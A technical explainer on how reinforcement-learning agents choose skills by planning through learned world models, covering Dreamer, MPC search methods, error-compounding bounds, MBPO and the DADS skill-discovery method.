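# Choosing skills by planning through a learned world model

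## Background: skills, world models and the choice between them

Choosing skills by planning through a learned world model is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to behave from numerical rewards. The agent first acquires a set of skills (reusable behaviours that each last several time steps) and a world model (a learned model that predicts the results of its behaviour). When a new task arrives, the agent uses the model to predict the outcomes of its skills, scores those outcomes and carries out the skill with the best score.

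A four-legged robot has already learned to trot, sidestep and turn, and an operator gives it the coordinates of a target a few metres behind it. If the robot has twelve motors and sends each one a new command twenty times a second, a ten-second walk takes 2,400 commands, and nearly every random choice of those commands makes the robot fall over. If it instead picks one gait every half second, the same walk takes 20 choices. Most random sequences of gaits still miss the target, but the robot stays on its feet, and 20 choices are far easier to search than 2,400. The remaining problem is to find which gaits to use, and in which order, without retraining the robot for this target.

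### Decisions, rewards and returns

The usual formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) describes it as a loop. At each time step t, the agent perceives a state sₜ and picks an action aₜ. One step later, the environment produces a reward rₜ₊₁ and a new state sₜ₊₁, with probabilities that depend only on sₜ and aₜ. The word "Markov" refers to this independence from earlier history. For the robot, the state consists of the body's pose and the joints' angles and speeds, the action is the set of twelve motor commands, and the reward could be how much closer the robot got to the target point during the last time step.

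A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum

rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

and the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and at γ = 0.997 for about 74%. The value of a state under a policy is the return that the agent can expect from there on.

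A robot with a camera has to infer its state from a history of images, because a single image leaves out information such as speed. This makes the problem a partially observable MDP. An encoder infers the state by turning images or sensor readings into a compact vector called the latent state.

The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, found no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Work on skill selection uses the term fairly narrowly, for a model that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and what the agent does. Feeding the model its own predictions, step after step, gives an imagined rollout.

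### Skills as options

Sutton and colleagues also gave the standard formal definition of a skill, which they called an "option". An option has three parts: an initiation set (the states in which the agent may start it), a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. Their example is opening a door. The option is available where there is a door, the policy is to reach for the knob and turn it, and the option ends once the door is open. An ordinary action counts as an option that lasts one step.

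More recent systems mostly use a simpler arrangement, in which one neural network serves as the policy for every skill and takes a skill vector z as an extra input. One value of z might make the agent trot and another make it turn. The agent holds z for a fixed number of steps k, the skill length, and then picks again. Such a skill is an option that can start in any state and ends by timeout. Sutton and colleagues allowed for timeouts by letting an option's decisions depend on everything since it began, including how long it has been running.

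Their first theorem is what makes planning with skills legitimate. Any MDP together with a fixed set of options forms a semi-Markov decision process, in which one decision may last several steps, and the usual planning and learning methods carry over. The planner needs a model of each option that predicts where the option will end and how much discounted reward it will collect on the way. The best achievable value of starting option o in state s is then

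Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′)],

where s′ is the state in which o ends after k steps and the maximum runs over the options o′ available there. Today's skill dynamics models descend from this. Some predict one step ahead while the agent holds z, and others jump straight to the skill's end.

Planning with skills can take fewer rounds of computation, but it can also limit what the agent achieves. Sutton and colleagues showed both effects in a toy world of four connected rooms. When they planned with single-cell moves, correct values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round. With options that walk to a doorway, correct values covered all four rooms after two rounds. But when they moved the goal from a doorway to the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could never reach it, so the planner needed the single-cell moves as well. If the models are correct,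 a plan over skills achieves its predicted value, but that value is only the best available with those skills. For example, a robot whose every gait lasts half a second may well overshoot its target by part of a stride, however good its planner is.

Running each skill to its end can also be wasteful. The same paper proves that an agent does no worse, and may do better, if it drops a skill midway whenever switching has a higher value than continuing.

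### Before the task and after it

Agents of this kind learn in two phases. In pre-training, the robot moves about without a task, and its recordings train the encoder, the world model and the skills. Because there is no task reward yet, the skills need a substitute, such as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states or for behaving differently enough that an observer could tell the skills apart. In fine-tuning, the agent is given a task and a reward for it. It can then learn a reward predictor (a function that assigns a reward to an imagined state) and perhaps a meta-controller (a policy that picks skills). It may also keep adjusting the skills and the world model.

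In zero-shot planning, the agent does not train on the new task, so it needs a way to score outcomes without having tried any. This is easy for the robot if the world model predicts coordinates, because the score is the distance to the point.

Results are harder to compare when systems stop training their skills at different points. If one agent keeps training its skills during fine-tuning and another freezes them, the first may score higher because its skills improved, even if it is no better at choosing among them.

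### Four ways to pick a skill

The crudest way to choose a skill is to try each one in the environment and keep the one with the highest return. This works for a dozen skills if a single one can do the whole job. It becomes impractical for sequences, because eight gaits give 4,096 possible sequences of four, and each has to be walked in the environment.

A meta-controller trained on real experience instead generalises from its trials. Sutton and colleagues describe one such method, SMDP Q-learning. After each option ends, the agent moves its estimate Q(s, o) a fraction of the way towards r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′), where r is the discounted reward it collected during the option's k steps. In the four rooms, agents with doorway options reached the goal much faster than agents with single-cell moves, even in the first episode. With this method, the robot would still have to walk a lot for every new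 task.

The same kind of learning can run on imagined rollouts, so the practice happens inside the world model and requires computation instead of walking. After training, picking a skill takes one pass through a network. However, each new task requires another round of training, and the meta-controller learns any mistakes in the world model.

With search at decision time, the agent trains no selector. It imagines many sequences of skills from its current state, executes the start of the best one, and searches again. A new goal requires only a new score, but the search takes computation at every decision. Only the last two ways use a world model, and both have been well tested in the Dreamer family of agents and its forerunner PlaNet, though with single actions instead of skills.

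### The Dreamer design

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its world model has these parts:

- A sequence model, a recurrent network, keeps a running memory hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, eₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
- An encoder combines hₜ with the current image and draws a code eₜ. The pair (hₜ, eₜ) is the latent state.
- A dynamics predictor guesses eₜ from hₜ alone, which allows the model to run on without new images.
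- A reward predictor and a "continue" predictor read the latent state and estimate the reward and whether the episode goes on.
- A decoder reconstructs the image from the latent state.

The split between memory and sampled code goes back to PlaNet, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) presented in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. A purely deterministic model can't represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its inaccuracies. A purely stochastic model has trouble retaining information for more than a few steps.

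Training adjusts the model's parts to predict images, rewards and episode ends, and to bring the dynamics predictor's guess close to the encoder's code. The decoder supplies a training signal but plays no part in choosing actions. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) introduced the first Dreamer in *Dream to Control* and found that reward prediction alone was insufficient for learning good latent states, while image reconstruction worked best on most tasks. Image reconstruction is also convenient for pre-training because images are available before any rewards.

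Two more networks learn behaviour. The actor is a policy over actions, and the critic estimates the return from each latent state. Training goes as follows in DreamerV3:

1. Take latent states from recorded experience as starting points.
2. From each one, let the actor pick actions and the world model predict the results, for 16 steps.
3. Work backwards through the rollout to compute a target return for each state, Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁). Here vₜ is the estimate of the critic, cₜ is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise, and λ sets how far the target trusts the imagined rewards over the critic. At the last step the target is simply the critic's estimate.
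4. Train the critic to predict these targets, and the actor to make actions more likely when they did better than the critic expected.

The critic lets DreamerV3 account for rewards beyond the sixteenth step. In the real environment, DreamerV3 samples each action from the actor "without lookahead", so it simulates future steps only during training. PlaNet has no actor or critic and instead searches through the same kind of model before every action.

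*Dream to Control* compares the first Dreamer with PlaNet on 20 simulated control tasks. After five million environment steps, Dreamer averaged 823 points and PlaNet 332. Dreamer took about 3 hours to train per million steps, and PlaNet took 11. PlaNet counts only the rewards within its planning horizon, and Hafner and colleagues found that an actor trained without a critic was short-sighted in the same way. At least part of the gap in scores therefore comes from Dreamer's critic, so the comparison doesn't establish that search is inferior. A planner could also use a critic, by adding its estimate to the end of each imagined plan.

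Hafner's publication list places PlaNet in 2019, the first Dreamer in 2020 and the second version, which moved to discrete codes, in 2021, by conference date. DreamerV3 appeared in *Nature* in April 2025, with results on more than 150 tasks under a single configuration. The newest version, Dreamer 4, is described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025). It replaces the recurrent network with a transformer and trains in separate stages. The world model first trains on recorded video of the game Minecraft, then gains policy and reward outputs conditioned on a task, and finally the policy improves on imagined rollouts. Task information can't flow back into the predictions, so the model responds only to actions. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded data, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard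 actions. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the drawback of using a transformer is that the model is slower to sample from. That would hurt a planner more than it hurts Dreamer, since a planner needs new rollouts at every decision.

To choose skills instead of actions, the actor can output a skill vector z and hold it for k steps, which makes it a meta-controller trained in imagination. Alternatively, a planner can replace the actor and search over sequences of z.

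### Searching at decision time

Most such searches run inside model predictive control, or MPC:

1. Observe the environment and encode the current state.
2. Search for a good plan up to the planning horizon, using the world model.
3. Execute only the first action, or the first skill.
4. Move the horizon forward and start again from the new observation.

Replanning limits the harm from a bad prediction, because the next observation corrects it. The simplest method for step 2 is random shooting, which draws many plans, scores each and keeps the best. Honda (2025), in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, points out that the number of samples random shooting needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This is another reason to search over 20 skill choices and leave the motor commands to the skills.

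The cross-entropy method, CEM, uses its samples to decide where to sample next. In PlaNet it works like this:

1. Start from a normal distribution over plans, with mean zero and variance one.
2. Draw a batch of plans, imagine each one and add up its predicted rewards.
3. Keep the best few (the "elites") and set the mean and variance to theirs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then return the mean.

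The reward predictor reads the latent state, so PlaNet never has to generate an image while it searches.

Model predictive path integral control, MPPI, gives every sample a say:

1. Draw plans from a normal distribution around the previous plan, with a fixed spread.
2. Imagine each plan i and compute its score Rᵢ.
3. Set the new plan to the weighted average of all samples, where the weight of plan i is exp(Rᵢ/τ) divided by the sum of exp(Rⱼ/τ) over all plans j.

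The temperature τ controls how strongly the average favors better plans. Near zero, the best plan gets nearly all the weight, and at very high values all plans are weighted almost equally.

In its basic form, MPPI needs only one round of sampling, but a fixed spread can limit its performance. *Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral* (Keshavarz, Ramirez-Serrano and Khadiv, 2025) compared plain MPPI with a hybrid that also refits the mean and the spread to elites, on a simulated four-legged robot. Both used 30 samples per decision. The hybrid climbed a flight of stairs in 30 seconds, while MPPI took 53 seconds, and only the hybrid got onto a 45 cm box. Both methods used a physics simulator as the model, so the difference comes from the search, and the comparison does not test learned predictions.

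### One MPPI update by hand

Suppose the robot's skill vector is a single number, positive for turning left and negative for turning right, and the planning horizon is two skills. The previous plan was (0, 0), which means going straight ahead twice. The planner samples three candidate plans around it and uses the world model to predict the outcome of each. A candidate's score is minus the predicted remaining distance to the target in metres, and the temperature is 1. Subtracting the best score from all three keeps the numbers small without changing the weights.

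| Plan | First skill | Second skill | Score | exp(score − best) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.0 | −1 | 1.000 | 0.705 |
| B | 1.0 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.368 | 0.259 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.5 | −4 | 0.050 | 0.035 |

The new first skill is 0.705 × 0.5 + 0.259 × 1.0 − 0.035 × 0.5, or about 0.59. The new second skill is 0.705 × 0.0 − 0.259 × 0.5 + 0.035 × 0.5, or about −0.11. The robot runs skill 0.59 for its full length, observes where it ended up, and plans again around the rest of the old plan.

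Random shooting would have picked plan A, with a first skill of 0.5. One round of CEM with two elites would have averaged A and B to get 0.75. At a temperature of 10, MPPI would have moved only to 0.39, because even the poor plan C would have kept 28% of the weight.

The robot now executes an averaged plan that it never simulated in the world model. This is usually harmless, but Honda warns that averaging two good routes around an obstacle can produce one that heads straight at it. Averaging skills also requires a skill vector halfway between two others to produce roughly intermediate behaviour, which depends on how the skills were obtained.

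### What the choice depends on

When a planning agent fails, the search may be at fault. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed only the planner for three published world models. For two of them, the standard planner draws every action independently. On a block-pushing task, it runs CEM with 300 samples, 30 elites and 30 iterations, which is 9,000 rollouts per round of planning. Yin and colleagues instead drew one action per model step and held it throughout that step, which lasts five environment steps in those two models. Holding an action is about the simplest skill possible, and it cut failures from 135 to 61 over 1,188 test episodes across all three models. At least 55% of the failures had therefore come from the search (38% at the lower end of their confidence bound). Having fewer numbers to search was not enough by itself,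 because the gain vanished when they still held each action but drew it from the narrower range covered by the standard planner's five-step averages. Independent draws partly cancel out over five steps, so the standard planner seldom tries the sustained movements that are common in the training data.

Search cannot make up for bad predictions, and the agent depends on two kinds, one of which comes from the reward model. Whether the reward model is a formula over coordinates or a network trained on examples, the planner searches for the states that score highest, including any that the reward model overrates.

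The other is the accuracy of long predictions. Each step of an imagined rollout starts from the previous step's output, so errors compound. When they introduced PlaNet, Hafner and colleagues listed accumulating errors and overconfident predictions outside the training data among the main difficulties of planning with learned models. DreamerV3 learns its behaviour from imagined rollouts of 16 steps, while the robot's ten-second walk takes 200.

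## Why prediction errors grow along an imagined plan

An imagined rollout carries errors from one step to the next, and they can grow or shrink depending on the situation. A small error in a robot's predicted lean becomes large within a second if the robot is balancing on two legs, but mostly dies away if it is standing on four.

### How far apart the real and imagined states can get

Suppose the robot carries out a fixed list of actions while the world model imagines the same list. Let dₙ be the distance between the real state and the imagined state after n steps. Two numbers limit it:

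- e is the largest error that the model makes in a single step from a correct state.
- L is the largest factor by which one step of the model can stretch the distance between two states. Its mathematical name is the Lipschitz constant.

To get from dₙ to dₙ₊₁, consider what the model would have predicted from the real state. That prediction lies within e of the next real state and within L·dₙ of the next imagined state, so

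dₙ₊₁ ≤ L·dₙ + e.

The gap starts at zero. Applying the inequality n times gives

dₙ ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = e(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

If L is 1, the errors add up to n·e. If L is below 1, old errors shrink, and the gap stays below e/(1 − L) however long the rollout is.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved this bound for random environments too. They measured the gap between the predicted and true distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. In their theorem, L is the stretching factor of either the model or the real environment, whichever is smaller, so training a very smooth model can reduce L. But *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a model much smoother than the environment can't follow the environment's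 sharper changes, which increases e.

With e = 0.01, L = 1.1 and 50 steps, the bound is about 11.6. By the end, the error from the first step has grown from 0.01 to about 1.07, while the error from the last step is still 0.01. If these distances are in metres and the robot acts 20 times a second, its imagined position could be 11.6 metres off after 2.5 seconds. A walking robot doesn't travel that far in that time, so the real gap would be smaller. The bound describes the worst case, in which every step multiplies the gap by 1.1 and all the errors are in the same direction.

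### Longer jumps and steadier skills

If five predictions that each jump ten steps ahead replace the 50 one-step predictions, and each jump has an error of 0.05, the bound falls from 11.6 to about 3.7. This assumes that the dynamics still stretch differences by 1.1 per step, which is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, per jump.

The skill itself can also stop differences from growing. Its policy reads the real state at every step, so it can react when the robot leans too far, which a fixed list of actions can't do. The relevant L is therefore that of the environment and the policy together. If it is 1, the error is at most 0.5 after the 50 one-step predictions and at most 0.25 after the five jumps.

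| | Differences grow by 1.1 per step | Differences don't grow |
|---|---|---|
| 50 predictions, error 0.01 each | 11.6 | 0.50 |
| 5 jumps, error 0.05 each | 3.7 | 0.25 |

Making fewer predictions and using self-correcting skills are separate ways to limit prediction error, and in this example self-correcting skills help more. An agent can have one without the other. It could predict one step at a time while running a very stable skill, or predict the outcome of a whole skill at once when that skill fails whenever something nudges the robot.

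Ten chained one-step predictions are off by at most 0.16 if L is 1.1, and by at most 0.10 if L is 1. A model that predicts all ten steps in one jump helps only if its error is smaller than that. It may not be, because the outcome of ten steps is usually harder to learn than the outcome of one, and the same recording contains fewer non-overlapping ten-step examples.

### From wrong states to wrong values

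A planner chooses between plans by their scores, so we need to relate errors in predicted states to errors in value. The standard result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a short proof of the lemma and then improves on it.

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ). Suppose the model gets each reward wrong by at most ε, and puts at most a share p of the probability on the wrong next states. Fix a policy, and let D be the largest difference between its true value and its value in the model. Three things contribute to D:

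1. The immediate reward is off by at most ε.
2. The misplaced probability p can land on states that are worth up to 1/(1 − γ) too much or too little, one step later. This adds at most γp/(1 − γ).
3. From the next state on, the model's values are again off by at most D, which adds γD.

So D ≤ ε + γp/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives

D ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γp/(1 − γ)².

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter. Reward errors are multiplied by this horizon, and prediction errors by nearly its square. Acting on the policy with the highest value under the model loses at most 2D, because the model may underestimate the value of the truly best policy by up to D and overestimate the value of the chosen one by up to D.

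The bound becomes useless quickly. At γ = 0.99, a model with perfect rewards that misplaces 1% of the probability per step could be off by 99, when the highest possible value is 100. Lobel and Parr found that the usual proof lets the model misplace another 1% at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. They instead tracked the share of probability that is still in the right place after t steps, which is at least (1 − p)ᵗ. This gives

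D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − p)),

or about 50 in the same example. No better bound is possible with only this information, because they also constructed a case that reaches it exactly. In the real environment the agent stays forever in a state that pays 1, and in the model it leaks out at a rate of p per step into a state that pays nothing. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this result that further progress has to come from how the model learns, since tighter analysis has little left to offer.

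Skills offer another way out, because they change the horizon. If every skill lasts k steps and the model predicts its end, the last term in the recursion becomes γᵏD, and the bound becomes

D ≤ (εₖ + γᵏpₖ/(1 − γ))/(1 − γᵏ),

where εₖ and pₖ are the errors for a whole skill. With γ = 0.99 and k = 10, the effective horizon shrinks from 100 steps to about 10.5 skills. A skill model with perfect rewards that misplaces 1% of the probability per skill would be off by at most 9.5, instead of 99. If it misplaces 10.5% per skill, the gain is gone.

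Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Temporally Abstract Partial Models*, proved a related bound for models that cover only the options worth considering in each state. This bound also improves as options get longer, because it depends on the discount over a whole option. Lobel and Parr's own extension to options doesn't improve this way, because it has to cover options that stop after a single step. Chaining fewer predictions reduces compounding but doesn't remove it. Many long-range models learn partly from their own shorter-range predictions, and *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning with skills, warns that such models can accumulate bias over long timescales.

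For robots, the simulation lemma treats a one-millimetre error in where a foot lands as just as wrong as a one-metre error, so it can't account for a skill pulling the robot back on course. The distance-based bound can, because it depends on the size of the error. For example, if the score is minus the final distance to a target, an error of 0.25 metres in the predicted final position changes the score by at most 0.25.

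### Search favors overrated plans

People usually report a model's error as an average over recorded data, but a planner executes only the plan with the highest predicted score. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it.

If an agent compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the model's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero, the highest score will be about 3.2 standard deviations too high on average. With 10 plans it would be 1.5, and with 10,000 it would be 3.9. Because the agent carries out the plan with the highest score, a model that is accurate on average still badly overestimates how well that plan will do.

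If the plans are equally good, choosing the one with the highest score does no harm, though the result will probably fall short of the prediction. But the agent can choose a worse plan when the model predicts some plans more accurately than others. Suppose we add a familiar plan that is truly better by two standard deviations, and the model scores it exactly right. At least one of the 1,000 poorly understood plans will almost certainly still score higher. More search makes this worse, because the good plan's score stays the same while the highest score among the others keeps rising.

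Model errors can mislead real planners less or more than they do in this toy case. Similar plans share most of their errors, so 1,000 samples contain far fewer than 1,000 independent mistakes. But CEM and MPPI draw later samples near the early ones that scored best, so if the model overrates some region, the search moves into it. Skills probably help because they keep the planner away from most of the unusual action sequences missing from the training data. They don't help with unusual orders of skills, which may also be missing from the data.

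### Measured error growth

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested what makes errors grow. They built a linear system with three state variables and one action, where they could set how much a disturbance shrinks or grows at each step. They trained neural networks on 100 trajectories to predict one step ahead, fed each prediction back in as the next input, and compared the results with 100 new trajectories.

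In the stable systems, the error quickly settled at a steady level. As the factor approached 1, accuracy fell sharply, and above 1 the error grew too fast to compute usefully. This is the pattern we would expect from the distance-based bound. More random noise made predictions worse overall but did not make the error grow faster. Going from 3 state variables to 81 did not make it grow faster either, as long as the strength of the dynamics was controlled. Changing the size and depth of the network or the amount of training data made little difference on this system. If these results carry over to robots, an agent gains more from choosing stable skills than from improving its one-step model.

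It is unclear how far this carries over. On three simulated robotic tasks, no type of model was consistently the most accurate. When errors did level off, the predictions were in most cases already useless for control. A low average error can also be misleading. On the linear system, a model that always predicted zero had about as low an average error as the neural network, but a planner could not use it.

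Lambert and colleagues also used recordings from a real 27-gram quadrotor, mostly of flights lasting one to five seconds. Models trained at a lower control frequency predicted more accurately over the same number of steps, even though those steps covered more time. This gives some support to making fewer predictions that each cover more time, although the models for the two frequencies were trained on separate datasets.

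### How long rollouts should be

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, avoided long rollouts altogether. Their method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), works as follows:

1. Act in the environment and store what happens.
2. Train a group of models on the stored data. Each one predicts the next state and the reward, and each prediction comes from a randomly picked member of the group.
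3. Pick stored real states, and from each one let the current policy run for k steps inside the model.
4. Train the policy and its critic on these short imagined rollouts.

A rollout that starts from a real state never has to be as long as the task. In the guarantee that Janner and colleagues derived, using k-step rollouts from real states changes the factor on the model error from γ/(1 − γ)² to k/(1 − γ), ignoring a shared constant. The new factor is about 20 times smaller at γ = 0.99 and k = 5. The first version of their guarantee was tightest at k = 0, which means not using the model. They then measured how model error rises as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data, and found that it rose more slowly for models trained on more data. When they put a measured rate into the formula, short rollouts could be worthwhile.

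On a simulated four-legged "ant", MBPO reached in 300,000 environment steps the performance that the same policy learner reached in 3 million steps without a model. On a one-legged hopper, they also compared rollout lengths:

| Rollout length (environment steps) | Result on the hopper |
|---|---|
| Growing from 1 to 15 during training | Best |
| 1 throughout | Kept much of the benefit |
| 200 | Model still fairly accurate, but worse learning than with short rollouts |
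| 500 | Too inaccurate for effective learning |

The MBPO paper also looked for signs that the policy was exploiting the model's mistakes. On the hopper, returns in the model and in the environment agreed closely, and across all the paper's tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. So exploitation isn't inevitable, at least when rollouts are short and begin at real states. But this is less reassuring for a planner, because MBPO gradually improves one policy rather than searching among thousands of plans. The success of one-step rollouts also doesn't mean that a planner should look only one step ahead, because MBPO has a critic to estimate the return from later steps.

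### Predicting several steps at once

One way to avoid feeding a model its own output is to train a separate network for each number of steps ahead. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) trained H such networks in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*. Network h takes the current real state and a list of h actions, and predicts the state h steps later. If a policy picks the actions, it uses the prediction from network h − 1 only to choose the next action, and every network still starts from the same real state.

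For deterministic environments, they showed that the larger part of the error in an H-step value then grows with H − 1 instead of H(H − 1)/2, which at H = 8 is 7 instead of 28. A smaller part still grows with H(H − 1)/2 because longer lists of actions are harder to learn from. On three small control problems (balancing a pole, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft), with up to eight steps of lookahead and 100 runs each, the multi-step model matched or beat the one-step model every time. Training takes H times as much computation, but total running time less than doubled.

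A skill model that directly predicts the state at the end of a skill uses the same idea, but it needs only the skill vector z as input instead of the full list of actions that the multi-step model needs. The skill's policy chooses the actions, so the skill model can't evaluate any behaviour outside the set of skills.

Jumping also skips the intermediate states and their rewards. In *Multi-timestep Models for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Benechehab, Paolo and colleagues (2023) trained models that predict 1, 2, 4, 10, 50 or 100 steps ahead on a task where a cart has to swing up a pole, and chained each one to reach 100 steps. On data from a half-trained policy, accuracy improved steadily with the length of the jump. On data from random actions, only the 50-step and 100-step models were clearly more accurate than the others. None of the models could be used directly for planning, because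 they gave no intermediate rewards. A skill model therefore needs either a reward that depends only on where the skill ends, or a separate prediction of the rewards collected along the way.

Benechehab and colleagues instead kept the one-step model and trained it on its prediction errors at several numbers of steps ahead, giving less weight to more distant steps. This matched or beat ordinary training, and the advantage was clearest when they added noise to the observations. The weights matter, since training only on the error two steps ahead made the model worse at predicting one step ahead.

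### Planning only as far as the model is good

According to Lambert and colleagues, most work on MPC uses a horizon of 20 to 30 environment steps but does little to check how accurate the model is at that range. A single horizon also works poorly when the model is accurate in some places and wrong in others.

*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that lets the horizon depend on the state. The method treats the model's one-step error as a reward and trains a network to predict how much of it the agent would accumulate over the next h steps. It then computes the value of a state with every horizon from 0 to a maximum and averages the results, giving horizon h a weight proportional to exp(−E(s, h)/τ), where E(s, h) is the predicted accumulated error and τ is a temperature. Where the model is bad, nearly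 all the weight goes to horizon 0, which does not use the model.

The first test used a maze of four rooms and a model that was perfect in three rooms but predicted random positions in the fourth. With a maximum horizon of five steps, the method learned to use a horizon of about zero in the fourth room. It found the goal much faster than a learner without a model, while the same value method with a fixed five-step horizon diverged.

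When the agent had to learn the model at the same time, the adaptive method gave no improvement over the baselines on continuous control tasks. An error estimate is apparently hard to learn while the model it describes keeps changing. The method beat the baselines only after Xiao and colleagues restricted the model's training to the half of each batch with the lowest predicted errors. Among the fixed horizons of 1, 3 and 5 steps, a horizon of 1 was best in every one of these tasks. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) later applied the same general idea to MBPO, by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts accordingly.

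Yin and colleagues swapped the planners used with three world models and found that causes other than the search, including bad predictions, account for at most 45% of the planning failures (62% at the other end of the confidence bound). These causes also include bad scores and tasks that no plan could solve, so compounding prediction errors alone may account for a much smaller share. Still, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists compounding errors among the field's open challenges.

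### What replanning and value functions repair

Replanning after each skill resets the gap dₙ to zero, so the robot never executes a full ten-second plan based on a single prediction.

Even with replanning, the planner chooses each skill by comparing complete imagined plans. If the predictions are poor beyond the third skill, the scores used to choose the first skill are poor too. Replanning also doesn't help with a mistake that the model makes every time. In another of Xiao and colleagues' tests, the model's predictions ignored the maze's walls. A planner using such a model would walk up to a wall, observe that it hadn't passed through, and then plan the same route again. To escape, it would have to learn from the failure or give up on that route.

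Longer skills reduce the number of chained predictions needed to plan a given time ahead, but they also give the robot fewer chances to replan. A robot that runs each skill for ten steps at 20 steps per second can replan only twice a second, and in between it relies on the skill's own policy to handle surprises.

Adding a value function at the end of each imagined plan lets the agent use shorter rollouts, and Asadi and colleagues found it necessary in their planning experiments. However, the value function's errors are multiplied by γᴴ in the plan's score, where H is the number of imagined steps. With γ = 0.99 and H = 15, this weight is still 0.86, so shortening the rollout mostly replaces errors in long predictions with errors in the value function.

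Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how well trained the value function is. On the spacecraft task, Asadi and colleagues took 20 snapshots of a value network during its training and measured how much planning with a model improved on each. Early on, planning helped little because both the model and the values were inaccurate. It helped most midway through training, because the model learned faster than the value network. By the end, the values were good enough that planning no longer helped.

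In zero-shot planning, the agent has no value function trained for the new task. Unless the score it uses to compare plans already reflects long-term progress, it has to imagine far enough ahead to reach the reward. This requires either a model that stays accurate over many steps or skills that reach the reward in a few predictions.

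## DADS: skills trained to be predictable

A world model makes fewer mistakes if it only has to predict behaviour that is easy to predict. A model of one steady gait has much less to learn than a model of everything a four-legged robot could do with its motors, including falls and twitches. DADS, the method introduced in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (Sharma, Gu and colleagues, 2019), uses this by rewarding skills for being predictable. It learns the skills and a skill dynamics model together, before there is any task. When a task arrives, a planner searches over skill vectors, with no further training.

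### The objective

Let s be the current state, z the skill vector and s′ the state one environment step later. DADS maximises the mutual information between the skill and the next state, given the current one:

I(s′; z | s) = H(s′ | s) − H(s′ | s, z).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(s′ | s) is high if the next state is hard to predict from the current state alone, as when different skills have different effects. H(s′ | s, z) is low if the next state is easy to predict once the skill is also known. Both terms are low for a robot that always stands still and high for one that moves randomly whatever the skill, so in both cases the difference is about zero.

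Like DADS, VIC and DIAYN reward skills that an observer can tell apart. *Discovering Temporal Structure* classifies the three methods by how they identify a skill. VIC uses the state in which the skill ends, DIAYN uses the states it visits, and DADS uses the transitions it causes. Of the three, only DADS also learns a model for planning through this training.

The agent can't compute the mutual information directly, because it doesn't know the true probabilities p. Written out, the quantity is the average of log p(s′ | s, z) − log p(s′ | s) over the skills and states that occur in training. DADS trains a skill dynamics model q(s′ | s, z) to approximate p(s′ | s, z). With q in its place, the equation becomes

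I(s′; z | s) = E[log q(s′ | s, z) − log p(s′ | s)] + E[KL(p(s′ | s, z) ‖ q(s′ | s, z))].

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions are from the truth. It is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

I(s′; z | s) ≥ E[log q(s′ | s, z) − log p(s′ | s)].

Training improves the model and the skills in turn:

1. Draw random skills and run each one in the environment. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, one round has 2,000 environment steps, or about ten skills held for 200 steps each.
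2. Train q to make the recorded transitions as likely as possible. This shrinks the divergence and tightens the bound.
3. Compute a reward for every recorded step and train the skill policy π(a | s, z) to earn more of it, which raises the bound.
4. Collect fresh data with the new policy and repeat.

DADS trains the policy with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that needs no model of the environment. The policy therefore learns to coordinate the legs by trial and error, and DADS uses the model for the easier task of predicting where each gait leads.

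### The reward for a skill

The reward in step 3 should be log q(s′ | s, z) − log p(s′ | s), but p(s′ | s), the probability of the transition when the skill is unknown, is also out of reach. DADS estimates it by averaging the model's predictions over L random skills z₁ to z_L:

r = log q(s′ | s, z) − log[(q(s′ | s, z₁) + … + q(s′ | s, z_L))/L].

For continuous skill vectors, L is 500. If there is only a finite list of skills, the average covers the whole list.

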